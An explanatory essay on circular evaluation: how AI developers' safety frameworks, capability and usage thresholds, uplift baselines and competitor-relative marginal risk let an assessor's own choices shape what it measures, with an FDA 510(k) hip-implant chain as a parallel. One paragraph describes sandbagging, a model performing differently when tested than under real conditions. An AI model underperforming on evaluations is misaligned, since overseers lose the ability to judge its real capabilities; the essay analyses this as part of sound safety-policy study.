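# Circular evaluation when the measured quantity depends on the measurer's own decisions

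## What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation is circular when its result depends on the assessor's own decisions, which are often based on that same result. The problem arises when people measure or forecast something and then act on the result. AI companies do this when they test their own models and choose safeguards accordingly. Bank supervisors do it when they watch market prices for signs of trouble, and doctors do it when their prognosis for a patient helps decide whether life support continues.

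A hypothetical company is about to release an AI model and has to forecast how many misuse incidents the model will lead to in a year. Its policy is to add safeguards if the forecast exceeds 10. Its analysts know that there would be 15 incidents without the safeguards and 5 with them. If they forecast 15, the company adds the safeguards and 5 incidents occur. If they forecast 5, the company adds nothing and 15 occur. Any other forecast would also be wrong, because the year can only end with 5 or 15 incidents. More data would not help, because the analysts already know what would happen with and without the safeguards.

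They could still correctly give two figures, 15 incidents without safeguards and 5 with them, but they cannot supply the single number that the policy requires.

### The general form

Write q for the quantity of interest (here, incidents in a year), d for the decision and x for the forecast. The outcome depends on the decision, so q = f(d). The decision depends on the forecast, so d = D(x). A forecast of x therefore leads to the outcome f(D(x)), and a forecast comes true only if it satisfies

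q = f(D(q)).

A number that meets this condition is still true after the assessor has acted on it. It is called a self-consistent value or, in mathematics, a fixed point. The incident example has no fixed point, because f(D(15)) = 5 and f(D(5)) = 15. Analysts who set each forecast to the previous outcome would alternate between 15 and 5 indefinitely.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on predictions that alter their own targets, and combines the two steps into one response function from forecast to outcome. Keeping the steps separate is useful here because the company can rewrite D at will, whereas f describes how the world reacts to the safeguards.

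Changing D alone can change whether a true forecast exists. If the company raises its limit from 10 to 20, a forecast of 15 triggers no safeguards and comes true. If it lowers the limit to 3, a forecast of 5 triggers the safeguards and comes true. With any limit from 5 up to just under 15, no forecast comes true. A company has most reason to choose a limit in that range, because any other limit would lead to the same decision for every forecast between 5 and 15, leaving little point in forecasting. The problem arises because the company jumps from no safeguards to full safeguards at the limit. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, a bounded quantity always has a self-consistent value if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

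Some loops have the opposite problem, because more than one forecast would come true. Suppose a company forecasts what share of its programming an AI model will do next year. If the forecast is above 50%, managers reorganise the teams around the model, and the share reaches 70%. Otherwise, they leave the teams alone, and the share reaches 30%. Both 70% and 30% satisfy the equation, so each is a self-fulfilling forecast, whereas the incident forecasts were self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of both kinds. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the road busier.

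Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to notice because they pass the usual check. The company that forecast 30% finds 30% a year later and concludes that its analysts understand the model well. A forecast of 70% would have passed too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken such stable points to echo chambers, in which the data people collect never contradict the belief that produced them.

### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and uplift

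AI developers write their version of the rule D into a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, lists twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That count predates the 2026 revisions. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

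Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer has to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each area of danger it tracks. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would open an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In September 2026, the company placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, Astra, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

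*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives that developers could use. A compute threshold is based on how much computing power went into training a model, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The limit of 10 incidents in the invented case is a small-scale risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to depend on, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry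 body, reports that most companies do this.

More importantly for circularity, the company's decision to add safeguards does not change what a capability threshold measures. A model that can write a working exploit can do so whether or not the company has put filters and monitoring around it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0, defines its critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". This definition fixes the decision in advance by assuming no safeguards, much as the analysts do when they report 15 incidents without safeguards.

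Several thresholds depend on uplift, the extra help that a model gives its user. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 30 of 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The 10 successes without the model are the baseline. OpenAI calls this extra help "counterfactual assistance". A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

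### Where the decision enters

An assessor's decisions can affect the quantity an evaluation measures, its baseline or its threshold. The published frameworks contain examples of all three problems, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

In the incident case, the decision changes the quantity. Capability thresholds avoid this only if they concern ability alone, and some of the newer ones do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its triggers under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with grave consequences. Whether a model meets this usage threshold depends partly on what it can do and partly on how much work and access Anthropic gives it. OpenAI has a comparable entry for self-improvement. A model can reach the Critical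 level by cutting the time OpenAI takes to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The pace also depends on how many people and chips OpenAI assigns to the work, and on how freely it lets staff use the model. Both thresholds are reflexive, meaning that the assessor's own choices, including its response to the threshold, can raise or lower the quantity being measured.

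There is a reasonable case for accepting this. An AI system with wide access inside a company is more dangerous than the same system without that access, and a threshold that didn't account for access wouldn't reflect the difference. But the company can then bring a model back under the threshold by using it less. That may be the right response, or it may leave the company free to expand the use again after the assessment.

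Baselines move less visibly. In the laboratory example, suppose the comparison group also uses the company's previous model, and 27 of 100 now succeed without the new one. The new model's uplift drops from 20 points to 3, though the model hasn't changed, because the company's own earlier release turned a pre-AI baseline into a post-AI one. OpenAI and Anthropic both guard against this effect by naming a year, as OpenAI does when it specifies 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, where "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For the High level in self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect with how its own researchers worked in 2024. Without the date, the comparison would be with researchers who already had last year's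 model.

The developer also sets and revises the threshold itself. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Its published version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to track the threat more closely. In an entry from March 2025, the company commits to re-examining its capability thresholds whenever it moves up to a new set of safeguards. This is closer to circular, because crossing one threshold leads the company to reconsider the others. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come near the Critical level for cybersecurity.

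None of this proves that anyone changed a threshold so that a model would pass. Early thresholds were rough guesses, and a company would be foolish never to correct them. OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra, declaring two weeks after that report that the model had crossed it. But a reader who sees only that a model stayed below a threshold cannot tell how much of that result is due to the model and how much to the company's choice of threshold.

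Even a threshold with fixed wording leaves room for the assessor's judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that reaching this conclusion took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Such judgements can also affect whether outside review is required. Under the current policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise the review is optional, unless the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, requests one.

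### When the decision hides the outcome

Circularity also makes an evaluation harder to check afterwards. Suppose the company in the incident example forecasts 15 incidents, adds safeguards and counts 5. Its critics say the forecast was alarmist, and the company replies that the safeguards prevented 10 incidents. The year's records fit both accounts because they don't show how many incidents would have happened without the safeguards. Statisticians call this missing number a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the decision the assessor did not take.

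The loss can be total when a company withholds a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As long as the public has no access to that model, there can be no record of what the public would have done with it, so the decision cannot be checked against one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that, for predictive models in general, data gathered after the release of one model do not generally show how a different model would have performed after its own release. A self-consistent forecast does not prevent this loss. If the limit had been 3, the forecast of 5 would have come true, but the figure of 15 would still have gone unobserved.

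### Three problems that resemble circularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure gets worse once it becomes a target. If a company trains its model on questions much like those in a test, the score will rise faster than the model's ability. The incident example differs because the decision changed the number of incidents, while the count stayed accurate, since 5 recorded incidents are 5 real incidents.

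Conflict of interest is also distinct from circularity, though the two often occur together. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give a company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Independent reviewers can help with conflicts of interest, but they could not help with the forecast of incidents, because an analyst with no stake in the company who was bound by the same rule would find no true number either.

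A model may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI calls this sandbagging when the model's responses to an evaluation diverge significantly from its performance under real conditions. Here the model's behaviour distorts the result, whatever the assessor later decides. OpenAI plans to use a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. For the company with the limit of 10 incidents, better tests would only confirm the figures of 5 and 15 that its analysts already had.

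## Measuring a model's risk against models already released

AI developers increasingly assess a new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline. Safety engineers in other fields have traditionally assessed total risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They estimate how severe and how likely a harm is, first without safeguards and then with them. Measuring marginal risk also requires choosing a baseline, and developers have chosen very different ones.

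Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, that the total risk from a model is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Comparing its risk with a baseline can still be informative when the totals are uncertain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Analysts take a scenario such as a cyberattack and use the frequency of similar events, case studies and incident reports to estimate each of its parameters for a world in which the attackers have no large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A specialist reviews the figures, and the analysts then work out how much risk the language models add.

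Comparing risk with and without AI does not work for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority, because that cannot happen without AI. Koessler and colleagues likewise prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse and total risk for dangers that it creates. They add that a developer should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

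*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and concludes that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. In the laboratory example, the new model's uplift was either 20 percentage points or 3, depending only on the baseline.

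A post-AI baseline can include the developer's own earlier models, its rivals' models or both. Koessler and colleagues asked in 2024 which of these a developer should count. Some tests compare a model with the same company's previous one, such as the UK AI Security Institute's test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Williams and colleagues cite.

### How small steps add up

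Suppose a company allows each release to raise risk by at most 25% from its level just before that release, and each release raises it by 20%. If the risk starts at 100, it grows as follows:

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 120 | 144 | 20% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 144 | 173 | 20% | 1.7 times |
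| 4 | 173 | 207 | 20% | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 516 | 619 | 20% | 6.2 times |

All ten releases pass, and the risk ends up about 6.2 times as high as it began. If the company instead keeps the original 100 as its baseline and sets a limit of twice that, the first three releases pass and the fourth does not. The company could still release the fourth model if extra safeguards cut the increase from that model from 20% to 15%, which would bring the risk to about 199 and leave almost no room for a fifth.

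*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to "an exponential growth in risk". Stating the limit on each release's increase in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, slows the growth but does not stop it. If each release may add up to 25 points and adds 20, ten releases raise the risk from 100 to 300, and every one passes. With a fixed limit of 200 on the total risk, the company could not make the sixth release.

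The moving baseline also makes the result depend on the company's release schedule. A model that would raise the risk from 100 to 144 adds 44% and fails. If the company first releases a weaker model that raises the risk to 120, the stronger model adds only 20% and passes, because the earlier release raised the baseline.

Leaving a company's own models out of its baseline works for a company without rivals, because its baseline stays at 100 and the second model fails. It doesn't work when two companies take turns releasing models and each counts only the other's. Suppose Company A raises the risk to 120. Company B compares its model with A's and raises the risk to 144. A then compares its next model with B's and raises the risk to 173. These are the same figures as in the table, although neither company has counted its own models.

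The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on how they compare with the best closed models. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One on a par with them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance. A model that would need an outside audit today could therefore qualify for simplified tests in two years, with no change in what it can do, if closed models improve enough. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release does not determine how much harm the model could cause later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects the practice of justifying an open-weight release by comparison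 with the developer's previous one, calling it a slippery slope.

### What Anthropic counts

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, measured a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could relax its safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available, but not because other companies had released dangerous language models. The company reasoned that a catastrophic risk from its own model would not become acceptable because someone else's model posed the same risk. It also wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which developers weaken their safeguards to keep up with one another. Williams and colleagues note that the policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic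 would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. A footnote to version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, covers the case where a rival passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make the case for regulation to the US government.

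The same version fixes the baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. Anthropic would compare what attackers without specialist training could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources", assuming they had funding and up to a year. Another footnote explains that the policy aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023. A rival's release could therefore affect how Anthropic responded to a model crossing that threshold, but not whether the model crossed it.

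For testing its safeguards, however, Anthropic used a baseline with no fixed date. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". Those tools could include AI models from Anthropic or anyone else. As they improve, the same leaked information counts as a smaller increase in attackers' ability.

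Version 2.1 also compares Anthropic's new models with its earlier ones, in a way that makes it harder for small gains to add up without an assessment. Anthropic would fully assess any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. Suppose each new model has three times the effective compute of the one before. No model would reach the trigger if Anthropic compared it only with its immediate predecessor, but the second new model has nine times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so Anthropic has to assess it. A separate trigger, after six months of accumulated improvements, covered gains that the compute measure missed.

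Version 3.0 changed the policy more fundamentally in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now described safety as a collective action problem that no developer can solve alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still says that this situation has not arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

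The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three commitments that depend on competitors, two of them about highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
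- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's own choices affect whether some of these conditions hold. Its duty to delay lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up. Its promise to match other companies' precautions applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong precautions, so one competitor without them is enough to suspend it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not promise to.

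Version 3 also sets rules for using marginal risk as a justification, which Anthropic defines as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

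### What other developers count

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but two companies that each kept their safeguards slightly stronger than a third's could still weaken them as the third weakened its own.

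The clause concerns "another frontier AI model developer", so OpenAI cannot use its own earlier releases to invoke it. OpenAI also has a "net new" criterion for deciding which dangers to track. A harm meets this criterion if people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. OpenAI's earlier models are frontier AI, so releasing them does not stop a danger from counting as net new.

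In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but version 3.0 of its safety framework still lets it adjust its recommended security levels, for example if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of "other publicly available models" with weaker security. The clause does not restrict the comparison to other companies' models, so if Google published an open-weight model, it could in principle cite that model when setting the security for a later one.

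Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model meets the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each have a model that is enough to carry out an attack, the attack would still be possible without one of the models, so neither meets the threshold. The same would be true if Meta owned both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta as saying it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. The lower thresholds use degrees of uplift instead, and Meta also weighs the potential benefits of models below the critical threshold.

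The table lists the main clauses and whether each keeps the developer's own earlier models out of the comparison.

| Policy and clause | What the developer compares a model with | Own earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A world without other advanced AI systems | Excluded |
| Anthropic, March 2025, weapons threshold | Online resources of 2023 | Excluded if later than 2023 |
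| Anthropic, March 2025, test of safeguards | Other available tools | Not excluded |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Excluded if later than 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026, marginal risk analysis | Risks from AI systems other than its own | Excluded |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High level for biology and chemistry | Tools of 2021 | Excluded |
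| OpenAI, April 2025, adjustment of safeguards | Another developer's model with weaker safeguards | Excluded |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, security levels | Other publicly available models with weaker security | Not excluded |
| Meta, February 2025, critical threshold | A world without the particular model | Not excluded |
| Microsoft, February 2025, capability uplift | Current tools, including open-weight models | Not excluded |
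| Amazon, February 2025, weapons and cyber thresholds | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Not excluded |

Microsoft and Amazon may never have meant to count their own models, and Williams and colleagues say only that Amazon's wording may refer to AI models. But anyone checking the two companies' assessments would need to know whether those models count. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so its clauses may change.

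### Would holding back alone help?

The argument for taking rivals' models into account is simplest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from an unguarded model, strict safeguards on a second model with the same abilities may prevent very little harm. They still cost money and take time, and they may put the careful company at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable for a company to scale back its safeguards in such a case. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its framework, which says that another developer's unguarded model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk.

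A company that wants to act on this argument has to establish three facts, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can. The first is that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The second is that the rival's safeguards are weaker, though rivals may keep some of them secret. The third is that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

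For misuse, that last claim holds only if would-be attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Criminals may use a famous model because they have never heard of the riskier one, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone. The claim is even harder to defend for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company exposes more people even if its model is no worse than the first. For loss of control, two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster together carry a chance of roughly 2%.

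The argument about a lone pause raises a different problem, because it treats competitors' behaviour as given. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers include the risk they expect from rivals' future models, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Such forecasts are self-fulfilling, because companies have less reason to hurry if they all expect restraint and contribute to a race if they all expect one. Much of Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the word "unavoidably". A risk from competitors is unavoidable only if Anthropic's own pace, promises and lobbying cannot change it. The commitments tied to competitors' precautions suggest that Anthropic thinks it can sometimes influence that risk.

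Critics also object to the way marginal risk divides up responsibility. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opposes making the concept an accepted standard, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risks. It adds that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader disputed this with a deliberately simple model. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe enough. At least one developer succeeds with probability 99.2%, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28%. With two developers, it is 86.4%, so the third developer's marginal risk is only 2.88 percentage points.

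The author conceded that the original estimate was too naive, but the reader's numbers arguably make the objection stronger. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by 2.88 points. These reductions add up to 8.64 points, but a joint withdrawal would remove all 89.28, so more than 80 points of risk appear in nobody's assessment. As the discussion of *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges, the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination and the greater likelihood that someone will defect as more developers join.

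Courts have faced the same problem in cases of industrial disease. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who fell ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Some courts nevertheless hold every operator liable. Williams and colleagues see a similar risk of liability for AI companies, especially one that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor has none.

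Even perfect assessments might not prevent standards from falling. A single company that abandons its safeguards could trigger a sudden drop across the industry, or many small relaxations could add up unnoticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also warns of this gradual decline, which it calls a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and do not call for a ban on comparisons with competitors, but they say such comparisons should not become best practice without significant analysis and public discussion. They find the practice unusual in other industries, since an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe.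 In the drift calculation, that would mean an allowance of zero instead of 25%. However, a new train system may replace an old one, while an AI model is usually added to the models already in use.

EU rules for AI are less clear. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as letting developers make comparisons with open models when they assess security risks, such as model theft. It is uncertain whether developers may do the same for safety risks. The code has a separate provision for comparing a new model with a similar reference model.

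### Fixing the baseline at a date

The main remedy for drift is to compare every model with the models available at the same past date. If Anthropic measures a model against the best AI models of 2023, a 2025 release by Anthropic or anyone else cannot make a 2026 release look safer. The company also has less to gain from splitting one large advance into several small ones.

This works only if the date stays in the policy. Anthropic's March 2025 policy had one for attackers with basic technical backgrounds. Version 3.0 kept a historical comparison for the pace of AI progress but gave no baseline year in either of its weapons thresholds. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and by version 3.4 it again referred to 2023. The threshold for known types of weapon still has no date. This may matter little for now, because Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against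 that threat at least as strong as they are, so it could not relax them even if the measured uplift shrank. Such a promise would be less useful for a threat against which the company has no safeguards yet.

A past baseline is also hard to recreate. Anthropic conceded in version 2.1 that the comparison with 2023 was difficult to make in practice. Studies of uplift usually compare a model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. But banning chatbots from a control group in 2026 does not recreate the conditions of 2023. The volunteers may have learned laboratory methods from a chatbot the year before, and the web pages they find may contain AI-written text. If the control group does better as a result, the study will understate how much the model adds to what was available in 2023. Researchers could reuse results from their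 2023 experiments, but only for the tasks they tested then.

The world also changes for reasons other than AI. If a new vaccine made a virus much less dangerous, a model that helps people produce the virus would still show a large uplift over 2023, even though the expected harm had fallen. Anthropic's original rule dealt with this better than a fixed date does, because its baseline could reflect improved defences and newly available information while excluding other AI models. But those changes are hard to separate from the effects of AI. Software may become safer because AI models found and fixed its flaws, and dangerous instructions may become public because someone posted a chatbot's answer. An assessor would have to decide which of these changes to count, and a company that wanted a favourable result would have room to choose the ones that helped it.

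A fixed date does not solve the problem of many developers either, because most of these thresholds apply to one model at a time. Suppose ten companies each release a model that would, on its own, raise the risk from 100 to 190. Each stays under a limit of 200. If the danger is an attacker who will use whichever model is best, the total may stay close to 190. If each model causes accidents among its own users, the ten additions of 90 bring the total to 1,000. The fixed baseline in the drift calculation stopped the fourth release because the calculation included the combined risk from all the models, which a single company can rarely measure.

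Once the total has passed the limit, a fixed baseline also no longer shows whether withholding a particular model would make anyone safer, because every capable new model exceeds the 2023 standard by a wide margin. A post-AI baseline does show this. Developers could report both figures, using the fixed-date figure to judge whether the risk has become too high and the current one to estimate what a particular safeguard or delay would achieve. All ten releases pass when developers use the current figure for both purposes.

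*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is hard for any company to do alone. If ten developers have together raised the risk to six times its original level, one company may barely lower it by withdrawing its own models. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

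## Approving a product because it resembles one already approved

Since 1976, American law has let manufacturers justify a new medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which the law calls the predicate. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees, it clears the new device for sale under this route, known as 510(k) after a section of the governing act. The next manufacturer can then cite that device as a predicate, so the FDA's earlier decisions supply the baseline for its later ones.

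### How a chain forms

The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes belong to class I and infusion pumps to class II. Class III contains the riskiest devices, which Congress meant to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360c* of the U.S. Code, any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III. A device usually leaves that class by being found substantially equivalent to an existing device.

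To count as equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the manufacturer must also show that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but only the minimum it needs to judge equivalence.

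O'Reilly (2019), one of the drafters, writes in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that they intended the comparison as a temporary measure. They wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of the approval process for new drugs. Congress extended the measure in 1990 by letting manufacturers use predicates that had themselves come onto the market after 1976, as *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) explains.

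Suppose implant A was on sale in 1970 and nobody had run a trial of it. In 1985, the FDA finds that implant B, which has a new coating, is equivalent to A. In 1995, it finds that C, which has a larger joint, is equivalent to B. In 2005, it finds that D, made of a different alloy, is equivalent to C. The FDA now has three findings of equivalence, but nobody has tested whether any of the four implants is safe in patients.

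The legal standard allows no increase in risk at any step, unlike the limit in the drift calculation. If all three findings are right, D is at least as safe as A. But A may have been dangerous, and some of the findings may be wrong. If the FDA has a 95% chance of being right about each comparison, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of being right about all ten comparisons in a chain of ten.

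### The ancestry of a hip implant

The best-known chain belongs to the ASR XL Acetabular Cup System, a DePuy hip implant in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) used FDA records to trace its predicates, the predicates of those predicates, and so on, and identified 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 components for the hip socket and 15 balls and sleeves for the thigh bone.

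The ancestry went back to three metal-on-metal hip implants from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a news report from an association of regulatory specialists, quotes the article's finding that all three had gone out of use long before 2008. Patients with these implants had needed revision (repeat surgery) much more often than patients with other hip implants.

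The 95 devices form a branching family tree because a manufacturer can cite several predicates at once. The ASR XL resembled earlier devices in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and, less closely, its ball size, which was larger. No earlier device had combined all three features. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". It weakens the comparison even if each predicate was safe, because patients receive the combination, and nobody can learn from the earlier devices how its parts work together.

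In September 2008, two months after the FDA's clearance, Australia's joint registry reported a high revision rate among patients with the device. DePuy recalled it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide.

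Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the Australian registry's comparison of the device with conventional total hips showed the excess after nine months. That is plausible, though a trial of a few hundred patients could miss an early difference that a national registry would detect.

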